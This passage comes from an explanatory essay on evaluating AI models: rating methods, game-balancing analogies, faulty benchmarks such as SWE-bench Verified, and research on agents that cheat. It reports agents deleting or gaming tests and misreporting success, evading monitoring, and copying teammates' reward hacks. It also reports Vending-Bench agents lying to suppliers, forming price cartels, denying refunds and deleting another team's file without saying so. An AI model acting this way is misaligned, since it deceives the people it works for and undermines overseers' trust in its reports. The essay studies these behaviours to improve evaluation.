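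*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a simpler way to ignore copies in games with any number of players. It rates an option by how much a player would lose by always choosing it instead of following the equilibrium. A copy has exactly the same loss, so it adds no new information to the calculation.

Applying this method to 18 tasks from LiveBench, a benchmark for language models, produced a four-way tie for first place between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o. Each had a different strength. Claude did well at generating code, for instance, and Gemini at summarising. An ordinary average would rank the four, but the ranking would depend on how many tasks of each kind the benchmark contained. The tie means the best choice depends on the work a user needs done.

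### Game arenas in 2026

Game Arena uses an equilibrium rating for Werewolf, where a model's win rate depends heavily on which role it gets. The rating is based on an imaginary game in which two players choose models and a third chooses the role that best separates those models. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues applied the rating to 31,472 games between eight models. Gemini 3 Pro Preview ranked first and GPT-5 mini last.

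They also looked for cycles and found none in the full set of games. Random samples of 1,000 games, however, contained about two cycles on average, which were noise. An evaluator with only a thousand games might have concluded that the models had complicated strengths and weaknesses against each other, when they had a clear order. Elo and two voting methods ranked the models in the same order as the equilibrium rating.

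The ranking changed from one game to another. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first of 11 models at chess but eighth of ten at poker, while GPT-5.2 came first at poker and fourth at chess. The poker result is unlikely to be luck, because each pair of models played 20,000 hands and played every deal twice, with the seats and cards swapped.

*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, November 2026) combines ten games into a single leaderboard for the same platform. The leaderboard covers 39 models and 147,015 matches, and uses the Bradley–Terry model. Each game has the same total weight, so a game doesn't count for more because it has more matches. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 424 points, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 361, Claude Fable 5.2 with 356 and GPT-6 Astra with 313.

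Weighting the games equally doesn't solve the problem of copies. Five of the ten games are board games in which both players see everything: chess, checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes, and Lines of Action. If these mostly test the same ability to plan ahead, that ability determines half the score. Plomecka and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore redundancy when weighting the games and assume that a single strength can summarise each model. When they tried six other ways of combining the games, the rankings stayed similar, and at least four of the top five models were the same each time.

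A single strength rating can still hide how two models differ from game to game. In the leaderboard's first release, Claude Opus 5 had 247 points and GPT-5.6 Sol had 243. Head to head, Opus 5 won in the board games other than chess, while Sol won at bargaining and at poker, by 118 matches to 82. Someone choosing a model for negotiation would learn more from the individual results than from the four-point difference.

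The assumption also saves money. A program schedules fewer matches between two models once the fitted ratings show which is stronger, and more between close pairs. This cut the number of matches by 61.7% and the cost from an estimated $3.8 million to $1.4 million. In a test on an earlier chess tournament with all 6,120 games available, the program needed only 1,462 of them and always found the same top five.

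However, the program's confidence in how two models rank comes partly from their results against other models. It could stop scheduling matches between two models whose order seems clear from those results, even if the lower-ranked one would usually win when they meet. An evaluator who wants to find cycles would need to reserve some matches for pairs whose order already seems clear.

Other arenas rely on the same kind of rating. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026) converts final placings in ten strategy board games into pairwise wins and losses, then fits the Bradley–Terry model to them. *The Token Games* (2026) fits Bradley–Terry to the results of duels in which models set each other puzzles, and separately estimates how good each model is at setting and solving them.

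### Objections and the voting alternative

The strongest criticism of Nash averaging is that it can discard most of the evidence. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) applied it to eight programs on 54 Atari games, and only four games received any weight. Adding a human and a random player again left four games with weight, but only one of them was the same as before.

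Their results for AgentBench, a set of eight tasks for language models, are even harder to defend. Nash averaging gave weight to only two of the tasks, with 86.5% going to web shopping, the only task on which GPT-4 did not come first. GPT-4 therefore tied with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which it beat on most of the tasks. The method is designed to choose tasks as an adversary would, but few people who ask which model is better want to know how each does on the leading model's worst task. Marris and colleagues make the same complaint, so the task player in their version picks tasks that separate the models instead of tasks with low scores.

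Small changes in the data can also have large effects. Balduzzi and colleagues give a formula for an example with three agents. In one case, the first agent beats the second in about 82% of games, and the second beats the third about as often. If the first wins 49.5% of its games against the third, the agents form a slight cycle, and all three tie with a rating of zero. If it wins 50.5%, the cycle disappears and the first agent gets all the weight. The second agent's rating drops to −1.5, although its own results have hardly changed. An evaluator would need thousands of games to tell 49.5% from 50.5%.

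Lanctot and colleagues prefer to treat each task as a voter that ranks the agents, and to combine the rankings with a voting rule. Scores on different tasks therefore don't have to be comparable, which matters when one task measures time and another money. They favour a rule called maximal lotteries. For each pair of agents, the evaluator takes the number of tasks that rank the first above the second, subtracts the number that rank the second above the first, and then finds the equilibrium of the resulting table. Adding copies of an agent doesn't change the result. On the 54 Atari games, all nine voting rules they tried put the same agent first.

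Voting has drawbacks too. A task that an agent wins by 90% to 40% counts the same as one it wins by 41% to 40%. Copies of tasks also change the result, because each copy gets a vote. In the example with the login bug and the refund rules, the vote is tied one to one until the evaluator adds the copies, and then X wins four to one.

Whether that is a fault depends on where the tasks came from. If an airline includes 40 refund tasks because refunds make up most of its agents' work, those tasks should count 40 times, and Nash averaging would undo a sensible decision. If strangers submitted the tasks, nobody chose the proportions, so there is little reason to preserve them. An evaluator can also easily calculate several rankings from the same table. The choice of method matters little if the rankings agree, as they did for Werewolf, but if they disagree, readers should be told that the order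 depends on the method.

### A good ranking of bad scores

All these methods take the results in the table as given, a limitation Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge with the phrase "garbage in, garbage out". On the original ComtradeBench, models of very different ability had nearly identical scores, so no weighting of those scores could have revealed the differences that appeared after the repair.

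Some methods would make a broken task more influential. If an evaluator applies Nash averaging to raw pass rates and one task's verifier rejects every answer, the player choosing tasks would always choose that task, and every agent would tie at zero. A task that every agent can pass by cheating would do less harm, since it would normally get no weight.

Exploits that only some agents find are more dangerous for methods that look for tasks separating models. If one model passes a task by editing the tests and the others fail without cheating, the task separates them very well and could receive a large weight. High discrimination in item response theory can mislead evaluators in the same way.

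Games between models mostly avoid this problem because the rules determine who won, and a program can apply them exactly. But the score can still mix different abilities. In Game Arena's chess matches, models don't get a list of legal moves, and a model that proposes four illegal moves in a row loses. Weaker models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 often needed more than ten retries in a game, so their ratings partly measure whether they can keep track of the board. Keeping track of the board is part of playing chess from a written description, but it isn't the strategic planning that chess is supposed to test.

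An equilibrium can at least help an evaluator decide what to check. If four tasks out of 54 determine the ranking, a person can read every successful attempt at those four and look for cheating or faulty grading. After fixing any faults, the evaluator would have to recalculate the weights, because different tasks might then determine the ranking.

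## Balancing after release: League of Legends, Magic and SWE-bench Verified

Once people are using a benchmark, repairing a faulty task also changes what the published scores mean. Game studios have the same problem whenever they update a live game. Riot Games has published the rules it uses to decide which characters to change, and Wizards of the Coast has explained how a card that was far too strong got through its testing.

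### Riot's limits for four groups of players

In *League of Legends*, two teams of five fight over a map, and each player controls a character called a champion. Before the match, players can ban champions so that nobody can pick them. The developer, Riot, regularly releases patches that strengthen some champions and weaken others.

Riot's rough guideline was to balance League of Legends for fairly good players, but it often made exceptions, and players found its decisions inconsistent. Riot Games' */dev* (2019), a post on the developers' blog, replaced the guideline with limits for four groups. "Presence" in the table is the share of games in which a player picks or bans the champion.

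| Group | Who belongs to it | Too strong | Too weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Everyone below the top 10% | Win rate above 54.5%, or above 52.5% if players ban it very often | Win rate below 49% |
| Skilled | The top 10%, apart from the elite | Win rate above 54%, or above 52% if players ban it very often | Win rate below 49% |
| Elite | The top 0.1% | Ban rate above 45% | Presence below 5% |
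| Professional | Five leading leagues | Presence above 90% on one patch, or above 80% on consecutive patches | Presence below 5% |

In the first two groups, the upper limit on win rate depends on the ban rate because Riot treats frequent bans as further evidence of strength. Among average players, a champion with a ban rate below the average of about 7% could win up to 54.5% of its games, and one with five times the average ban rate, or 35%, could win up to 52.5%. If the limit falls linearly between those points, a champion with a ban rate of 21% could win up to 53.5%.

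Elite and professional players play too few games on any one patch for win rates to be reliable. Riot therefore looks at which champions they pick and ban, assuming that people who know the game this well recognise a strong champion. It doesn't treat popularity as a sign of strength for other players, because they keep picking some champions regardless of how well those champions perform.

A champion is too strong if it exceeds the upper limit in any of the four groups, but too weak only if it falls below the lower limit in all of them. The reasons, according to Riot Games' 2020 */dev* update, are that an overpowered champion makes the game less fair at whatever level it dominates, while Riot aims only for each weak champion to be strong for somebody.

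The groups are necessary because a champion's strength depends on who is playing it and against whom. Katarina wins much more often with players who have practised her than with newcomers. A champion like this can be both too strong for experts and too weak for beginners. Suppose it wins 47% of games among the 90% of players who are average and 56% among the 10% who are experts. Its overall win rate is 47.9%, so a designer who saw only that figure would make it stronger, which would make the experts' games worse. But weakening it may leave it too weak for everyone else, as the gaming site Fragster points out.

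In a post about the mobile version of League of Legends, Riot Games' */dev* blog gives the example of a champion, Master Yi, winning 56% of games among average players but less than half among better ones. Riot would probably weaken him. Better players presumably know how to counter him, but average players would still keep losing to him. Riot would probably leave another champion, Lee Sin, alone even if he won only 47% of games at every skill level, because champions that reward great skill can be very punishing when they are strong.

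Riot had to revise its rules within a year. The elite group mostly identified champions that were already too strong in professional play, so Riot widened it to the top 0.5% of players, which provided enough games to use win rates. During the break in professional play after the 2019 world championship, there were no professional matches to show which champions were too strong, and the rules unintentionally led Riot to strengthen many more champions than it weakened. Riot now compares each change's predicted effect with what happened after the patch. If more than half of its recent changes made champions stronger, it also considers weakening the best performers.

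As of one patch in mid-2020, 98% of the 148 champions were above the lower limit in at least one group. That standard is easy to meet, since 81% were above the limit among average players but only 30% among the elite and 36% among professionals. Riot also reports that fewer champions crossed its limits in 2020 than in 2019. It changed several of the limits between those counts, so the comparison is sound only if Riot applied the same limits to both years.

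Benchmark maintainers could use a similar rule, although none appear to have published one. They would repair a task if agents at any level of ability could pass it by cheating, and retire it as uninformative only if it did not distinguish between agents at any level. A task that is trivial for the best models may still be useful for comparing small ones.

### How Oko got through testing

In the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, players build their own decks. Oko, Thief of Crowns, is a planeswalker card from 2019. A planeswalker stays on the table and gives its owner an ability to use each turn, but opponents can attack it to get rid of it. Oko could turn other cards, including an opponent's best creature, into an ordinary Elk.

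Wizards of the Coast's *November 18, 2019, Banned and Restricted Announcement* (2019) banned the card Oko from Standard, a format that uses recent cards. Almost 70% of the decks at one championship had included it. Decks built around Oko won about 53% of their matches against other kinds of deck. Only one of the ten other most-played decks won more than half its matches against them, and only barely.

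Oko's 53% win rate understates its strength, because opponents had already built their decks to beat it. A champion with the same win rate and few bans would have been within Riot's limits. The figure also leaves out matches between two Oko decks, which always produce one win and one loss for Oko. If 70% of opponents play Oko, a deck that wins 53% of its other matches wins only about 51% overall, so a dominant card's total win rate moves closer to 50% as more players use it. Oko won even more often in Pioneer, a format with a larger pool of cards. Wizards of the Coast's *December 16, 2019 Pioneer Banned Announcement* (2019) reported that the leading Oko deck won nearly 60% of its matches against other decks.

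Hawley led Play Design, the team responsible for how strong new cards are. The company's explanation, given in Hawley's *Play Design Lessons Learned*, is that the team had not appreciated that Oko could make nearly every important type of card useless, including most cards that cost more to play. Melissa DeTora, another designer, said they had underrated the Elk ability as a defence, according to the news site Epicstream.

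While testing cards, the team was also reworking the deck that Oko belonged to, changing the costs of other planeswalkers, and trying different versions of Oko. In earlier versions, most of the card's strength came from an ability to steal opponents' cards, which was even less fun to play against. The team then redesigned the card several times late in development and lost track of how strong it had become. Test results from earlier versions would have been little help by then because the card had changed so much.

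Two of the team's general assumptions also failed. The testers counted on opponents attacking planeswalkers, but this is less reliable against one that can be played as early as Oko. Wizards also prints cards to guard against strategies that may become too common, and one of these, Veil of Summer, was so efficient that Wizards banned it on the same day as Oko. Wizards had deliberately been making new sets stronger for a year, which may have made an unusually strong card harder to notice.

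### Why the public finds more

*Game Balancing in Dominion* (Ford and Ohata, 2022) observes that even extensive playtesting often fails to show which cards will unbalance a game. In Dominion, players choose ten sets of cards for each game. The 24 sets considered in the paper give 1,961,256 possible combinations, not counting expansions. In the experiments, a program could play with any number of sets instead of exactly ten, and two cards, Witch and Bureaucrat, had influence scores at least four times as high as any other card's. The score depends partly on how often a player uses a card, so designers can use it to decide which cards to examine, but a high score doesn't prove that a card is too strong.

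After release, many more players try these combinations than a small team of testers can, and they copy whatever works. Suppose each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance per week of finding a particular winning strategy. Ten testers working for a year would have about a 5% chance of finding it. Among 100,000 players, about ten would find it in the first week, and everyone else could learn it from them.

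A public AI safety competition shows how unevenly such discoveries are distributed. From 16 to 27 November 2026, the security company Gray Swan ran a challenge in which people tried to make AI models break their rules. According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, but only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, ever succeeded. A small team may not include anyone with the right idea, and playing a few hundred more games can't make up for that.

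Numbers don't fully explain Oko, though, because the decisive ability was printed on the card. The public also had the advantage of testing the finished version, while the designers had been testing one that kept changing. Evaluators can reduce this disadvantage with little extra work by freezing a task before its final round of attacks and repeating the attacks after any later change, even a small one.

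### The withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of programming tasks made from real bug reports. Before releasing it in August 2024, OpenAI had each of 1,699 candidate tasks reviewed independently by three software engineers, and kept 500. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same.

Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible, OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

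The most common fault was a test that required a particular implementation, which affected 35.5% of the audited tasks. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the task description, so a correct fix that used a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that wasn't in the description. One task described a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three bugs.

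The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that were difficult for o3. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. That is still close to the 19% of tasks that the best model was failing, so further gains on the benchmark might have had little to do with programming ability.

OpenAI also found that some of the answers were in the models' training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible from the information given. In one of them, its reasoning included a detail from the software's later release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe three other models for up to 15 turns per task to test what they had memorized. All three could reproduce an original fix or exact details of a task description, and Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID. Rewriting a test does not remove this problem, because the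 model has already memorized the answer. The audit also did not cover a separate flaw that BenchJack has exploited in the program that runs SWE-bench's tests.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that too. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which two groups then reviewed. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and software engineers judged 249 to be. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was faulty and withdrew its recommendation. The reviewers looked only at flagged tasks, so they could not have found faults in the others.

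Some of these faults lowered scores and others raised them. The engineers' most common finding, reported in 9.4% of all tasks, was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. The AI agents reported this fault in only 4.1% of tasks. Evaluators who use AI to audit a benchmark may therefore miss many of the faults that inflate scores.

The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro have since released a second version. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) reports that they repaired or retired 480 tasks in 404 hours of engineers' work, or about 50 minutes per task. Rajan then had an AI model try to pass the tests with wrong solutions on 100 tasks from the new version, and it succeeded on 23.

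A stronger attacker might have found more. Using the same tests for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 found wrong solutions that passed in 22.4% of tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them in 57.8%. An audit therefore goes out of date as models improve, just as a Magic card can seem fair until players find the deck that makes it too strong.

### Comparing scores from different versions

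Patching a benchmark means its new scores can't be compared with its old ones. The example below uses invented numbers for a benchmark of 100 tasks. In version 1, ten tasks reject correct solutions and ten accept a cheat. Version 2 fixes both problems. An older agent never cheats, and a newer one cheats whenever it can.

| Tasks passed | Older agent, version 1 | Older agent, version 2 | Newer agent, version 1 | Newer agent, version 2 |
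|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 sound tasks | 48 | 48 | 52 | 52 |
| 10 tasks that rejected correct solutions | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 10 tasks that accepted a cheat | 4 | 4 | 10 | 5 |
| Total | 52 | 58 | 62 | 63 |

On version 2, the newer agent leads by 5 points. But if the older agent's only published score is from version 1, the difference appears to be 11 points, because only the newer agent's score reflects the repaired tests. Readers can easily make this mistake when both scores appear under the same benchmark name. A version number in the name and a public list of changes would prevent it. Gray Swan keeps a changelog for its tracker, which in December 2026 listed results for version 2.0 of one of its benchmarks.

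Version numbers warn readers not to compare two scores, but they don't provide a comparison. How much work that takes depends on what changed:

- If the maintainers only removed tasks, they can remove them from the old results too and recalculate. They need a record of which tasks each agent passed, and Rajan used public records of this kind for 134 submissions to SWE-bench.
- If they only changed the verifier, they can run it again on saved solutions, without paying for the language models. But an agent that cheated under the old verifier may have been able to solve the task honestly, and its saved solution can't show that.
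- If they changed the instructions, the tools or the environment, they have to run the agents again.

Rerunning all 134 submissions would cost roughly $47,000 to $67,000, at the $350 to $500 per run that Ge and colleagues reported for SWE-bench Verified, and some older models may no longer be available. A cheaper method is to run a few agents of different abilities on both versions and report how much each score changes. The changes will vary between agents, as in the table, so applying the same correction to every agent's score would be wrong.

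Maintainers could also compare agents on the tasks that did not change. SWE-bench Pro has at most 251 of these, since the second version changed or dropped the other 480. They are not a random sample, because the maintainers found nothing wrong with them, but agents' scores on them can be compared across versions. Researchers have begun to automate repairs, which will probably make new versions more frequent and such comparisons more necessary.

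### Transcripts as telemetry

Riot can see from its match records which champions players are banning. An evaluator's closest equivalent is the transcript, the record of everything an agent wrote and did during an attempt. Unlike the score, the transcript can show whether an agent that passed solved the task or copied the answer.

Reading thousands of transcripts takes people too long, so evaluators usually have a language model read them first. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on cybersecurity tasks and counts an attempt as cheating if the agent goes beyond the permitted scope or breaks an explicit rule. It checked its automated monitor against examples people had identified and revised it several times to reduce false alarms. It treats the results as lower limits because the monitor may miss some cases. The US standards agency NIST had people confirm every case of successful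 cheating it reported, but warns that its tool may have missed others.

AISI found that all five models it tested tried to cheat. GPT-5.4 tried in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), and Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, 7.8%, according to a Chinese news report, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). Some agents searched the internet for solutions, and some attacked systems outside the task. The models did not always admit to cheating when researchers asked, and their written reasoning did not reveal every case either.

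METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* supports the case for routine review. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, found 18 of the incidents during its own capability evaluations. In five incidents in the collection, an agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. But no agent disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its transcript, so ordinary monitoring could have caught every incident. The collection can't include incidents that nobody noticed, so agents may sometimes hide the evidence more successfully than it suggests.

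An evaluator who finds cheating must decide how to score it. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 10 and fails 30. Its score is 70% if the cheats count as passes, 60% if they count as failures, and 67% if the evaluator leaves those tasks out. Counting them as failures gives no credit for cheating, but it may understate the agent's ability, because the agent might have solved some of the ten honestly. Leaving them out lets an agent raise its score by cheating on tasks it would have failed. Publishing both 60% and 70% is most informative, since the agent's real ability probably lies somewhere between them.

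An evaluator can also design tasks so that cheating is easier to detect. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) planted exploits in Terminal-Bench tasks so that a program could tell when an agent used one. No person or language model has to interpret the transcript, but the program detects only the planted exploits.

Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, publishes the cheating rate as a separate result. Its reward hacking test puts agents in 25 scenarios across 11 environments and repeats each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

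In Gray Swan's scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A handful of runs could explain the gap between Astra and Sol, but not the gap between Astra and Flash. The rates describe behaviour in these scenarios only, so they can't be used to correct scores on another benchmark. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that developers can't train on them, which also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether each supposed cheat was actually cheating.

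Real use provides another check on an evaluation, much as public matches do for a game. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents at the research organisation Transluce and elsewhere. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests.

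### How cheating spreads between agents

Oko spread because players could see it winning. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tests whether cheating spreads in a similar way among AI agents that can see each other's work. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and fixed each experiment's design and predictions in advance.

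Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, so every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade agents from tampering with the tests or writing code for particular test cases. An honest agent could submit a correct solution that failed, or stop and report the problem. A cheating agent made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer that the test required.

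Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that showed each teammate's code from the previous round, labelled "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests and "rejected" if not. In the first round, when the file was empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, where agents read that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who saw an empty file without the sentence.

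Once agents could see a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A single example had a large effect on several models:

| Model | No accepted cheats in view | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. It still cheats sometimes. Its cheating rate on Gray Swan's test was 4.1%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI* (2026). Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

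Rejecting a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat still copied it or found their own way to cheat. When a note said that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, the share of agents who cheated fell from 96% to 68%. A "rejected" label discourages the cheat but leaves working code for it where other agents can see it.

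Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent in each network cheated in every round, and none of the code had labels. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat appeared to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share after three rounds was 12%.

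Warnings worked best before the system had approved the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if it was marked as accepted. The habit also carried over to a new problem in the same conversation, where 70% of agents cheated if they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had not. It largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

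The spread of Oko looks similar. MTG Arena Zone's *Wizards Confirm Next Banned and Restricted Announcement to be Made November 18* reports that at a qualifying tournament before the ban, two thirds of the top 102 decks contained the card, as did the decks of 12 of the 16 best-placed players. Others saw the strategy succeed and adopted it. Seeing teammates fail may also have led agents to cheat. In one of Vaid's experiments, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, compared with none of those who saw an empty record.

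But the players were following the rules when they looked for the strongest deck, while Vaid's agents copied something they had been explicitly told not to do. Players also developed counters to Oko, whereas the faulty test could not change in response to the agents. And when Wizards banned the card, nobody could play it in a Standard tournament again, but a "rejected" label doesn't prevent agents from copying what it marks.

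Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the percentages probably won't carry over to other work. Evaluators should still clear files left from earlier attempts, because agents that attempt a benchmark separately can copy each other only through those files. Agents that will work in teams need a different test, because a model that rarely cheats alone may cheat often after seeing that cheating works. Vaid recommends letting such agents see each other's graded work during evaluations, and marking code as accepted only after it has also passed hidden tests.

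## Hide-and-seek and Vending-Bench: strategies that are allowed but unintended

Vaid's agents broke an explicit instruction, so there is little doubt that they cheated. Other strategies break no rule, but the designer never thought of them. Somebody has to decide whether an agent that wins with such a strategy has shown skill and deserves the win, or has exploited a fault in the game.

### Riding on boxes

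In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek by having them play against each other. Each team has one to three agents, in a world with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. The hiders earn a point while all of them are out of sight and lose one if a seeker sees any of them. The seekers get the opposite. Agents can grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. The seekers can't move for the first 40% of each game, which gives the hiders time to prepare.

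Nothing in the reward mentions boxes or ramps, but the agents learned to use both:

| Games played in training | New strategy |
|---|---|
| From the start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters out of boxes and lock them |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to jump into the shelters |
| About 110 million | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there |
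| About 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box, then ride the box to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders lock every box before they build |

Riding a box, which Baker and colleagues call box surfing, is the only one of these strategies that relies on a quirk in the simulated physics. When an agent moves, the program applies a force to its body whether or not it is touching the ground. An agent standing on a box can therefore hold the box and move it along, which a person standing on a crate can't do.

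The researchers had expected the game to end with the locked ramps, so the last two stages surprised them. They kept box surfing and counted it among the six strategies, which made sense because they wanted to know whether competition alone would keep producing new behaviour. Box surfing would have been a fault in a test of whether agents understand how real objects move. They did rule out one other strategy in advance, which was for hiders to win by running away forever. An agent that strays too far from the play area gets a penalty ten times the normal reward.

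The hiders also learned to counter box surfing by locking the boxes, but their rewards kept falling afterward, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time.

Baker and colleagues concluded that competition can lead agents to learn skills that people recognise, such as tool use, without any reward for those skills. They expected that evaluating agents by watching them would become impractical as environments grew, so they also tested the trained agents on separate tasks, such as navigation and construction. On several of these tasks, the trained agents learned faster or did better than agents without hide-and-seek training. The differences were not drastic, so impressive strategies in one game were weak evidence of general ability.

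### Why Street Fighter II kept its combos

The best-known accidental strategy in fighting games is the combo, a series of attacks that hits before the opponent can react. The developers of *Street Fighter II* loosened the timing of its special moves to make them easier to perform. According to Screen Rant, this let players skip the recovery animation of certain attacks by starting a special move, which then landed while the opponent was still flinching.

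Some of the developers worried that this would ruin the game's balance. According to GGRecon's *How Street Fighter 2 Accidentally Invented Combos*, they first thought of fixing it, but found the game much more fun with combos and refined them instead. Akira Nishitani, the lead designer, gave a more modest reason: the team found the behaviour interesting, and "it didn't seem to cause any bugs" (quoted in Rose, 2013).

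These reasons are only partly useful to an evaluator, because a test doesn't have to be fun. But both players could use combos, and combos took practice, so keeping them in the game gave skilled players more ways to show their skill. An evaluator could similarly ask whether an unforeseen strategy requires the ability that the test is supposed to measure.

### A year in the vending business

Vending-Bench raises a different problem, because the unforeseen strategies agents use in it take real ability but are often dishonest. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, built it to find out whether an agent can run a small business over a long period without losing track of what it is doing.

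Early models often lost track. In one run that *Vending-Bench* (2025) describes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated its orders as delivered when they had not arrived. It could not restock the machine, searched for a support team that did not exist, and announced that it was closing the business after about 18 simulated days.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* made the business harder to run. The agent starts with $500 and has a year to earn as much as it can from one vending machine in San Francisco. It finds suppliers on the internet, orders by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Sales vary with price, weather, season and day of the week. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go bankrupt, and customers may demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The instructions tell the agent that only its bank balance at the end of the year counts.

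In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with each other, but each gets its own score.

The table shows average balances as of September 2026 from the version without competitors, and the conduct that Andon Labs observed in either version. Most of the figures come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

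| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented competing quotes, proposed or joined price cartels in all six arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected collusion about thirty times |
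| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices to suppliers |

Models also misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. In one clear case of lying, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda and had asked its supplier for $1.00, but the supplier refused. It then told a second supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the second supplier matched that price.

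Models have made price agreements since at least Claude Opus 4.6, which organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, as Futurism reported. It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied it. Agreements between agents often don't last. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in games between Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 broke 11 truces, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi, and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six games, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

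The model with the highest balance never lied, so dishonesty isn't necessary for a high score. But neither dishonesty nor good conduct guarantees one. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 started every cartel in five arena games and still finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.8 showed none of the deception seen in earlier Claude models but scored much lower than they did, partly because it fell for fraudulent suppliers.

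The balances in the table come from runs without competitors, so a refusal to join cartels cannot explain why Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5. The gap of about $1,900 is also smaller than the $2,094 margin that Andon Labs gives for Opus 5 alone.

We don't know how much the model gained by lying to suppliers. Restricted play could provide an estimate. Evaluators would run the same model with an instruction not to lie, check that it obeys, and compare the balances with and without the instruction.

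### Patch it, count it or score it separately

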